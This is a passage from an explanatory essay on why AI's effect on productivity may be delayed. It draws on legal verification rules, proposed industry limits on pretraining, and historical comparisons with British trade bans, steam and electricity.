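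AI companies also restrict some knowledge. According to METR, Anthropic limits the help that its model Fable 5 gives to people who want to build advanced AI. Britain similarly banned the emigration of skilled workers until 1824 and the export of much textile machinery until 1843, but neither ban kept British techniques in the country for long.

### Law and the length of delays

Laws can make checking AI's work a permanent requirement. A federal judge in Texas requires lawyers to certify that they have used traditional legal research to verify anything AI has drafted. If checking takes four hours on a motion that used to take ten, AI can make lawyers at most two and a half times as productive, even if it never makes a mistake. Such rules protect clients, but they also protect lawyers' jobs, so the profession may defend them long after AI has become reliable. Interest groups have delayed new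 products before. Britain's wool and silk producers got most printed cotton banned for 53 years.

AI companies may deliberately slow progress. Pachocki proposes that they agree on common limits for pretraining loss and other measures, and that no company pass a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan is open to shared measures but sees drawbacks in relying on loss. Companies that reached a limit on pretraining could put more effort into reinforcement learning, or use the time to find better training methods. A limit on one part of training might therefore change the direction of research more than its speed.

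Steam took about 80 years to have a large effect on productivity, electricity 40 and computing 25. AI might take less time because it runs on computers and networks that firms already own. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, a quarter of American businesses were using AI. In 1886, four years after Edison's first network, most factory owners had no electricity supply to connect to.

Electricity was slow to raise productivity mainly because owners had to redesign their factories, and firms may have to reorganise just as thoroughly to benefit from AI. AI could help them reorganise, for example by rewriting old software, but it could also make reorganising harder because models change so quickly. A hospital that tests a system for two years before using it will approve one that is several generations old. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes laws, evaluation methods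 and schools as struggling to keep up.

The historical delays are therefore a poor guide to any particular industry. Software developers began to act on AI's discoveries within months, because they could test a reported flaw and fix it without anyone's permission. Hospitals, courts and builders work under licences, liability rules and safety codes that usually take years to change. These slower sectors are a large part of the economy, so national productivity could keep growing at an ordinary rate for years after AI has transformed mathematics and programming.
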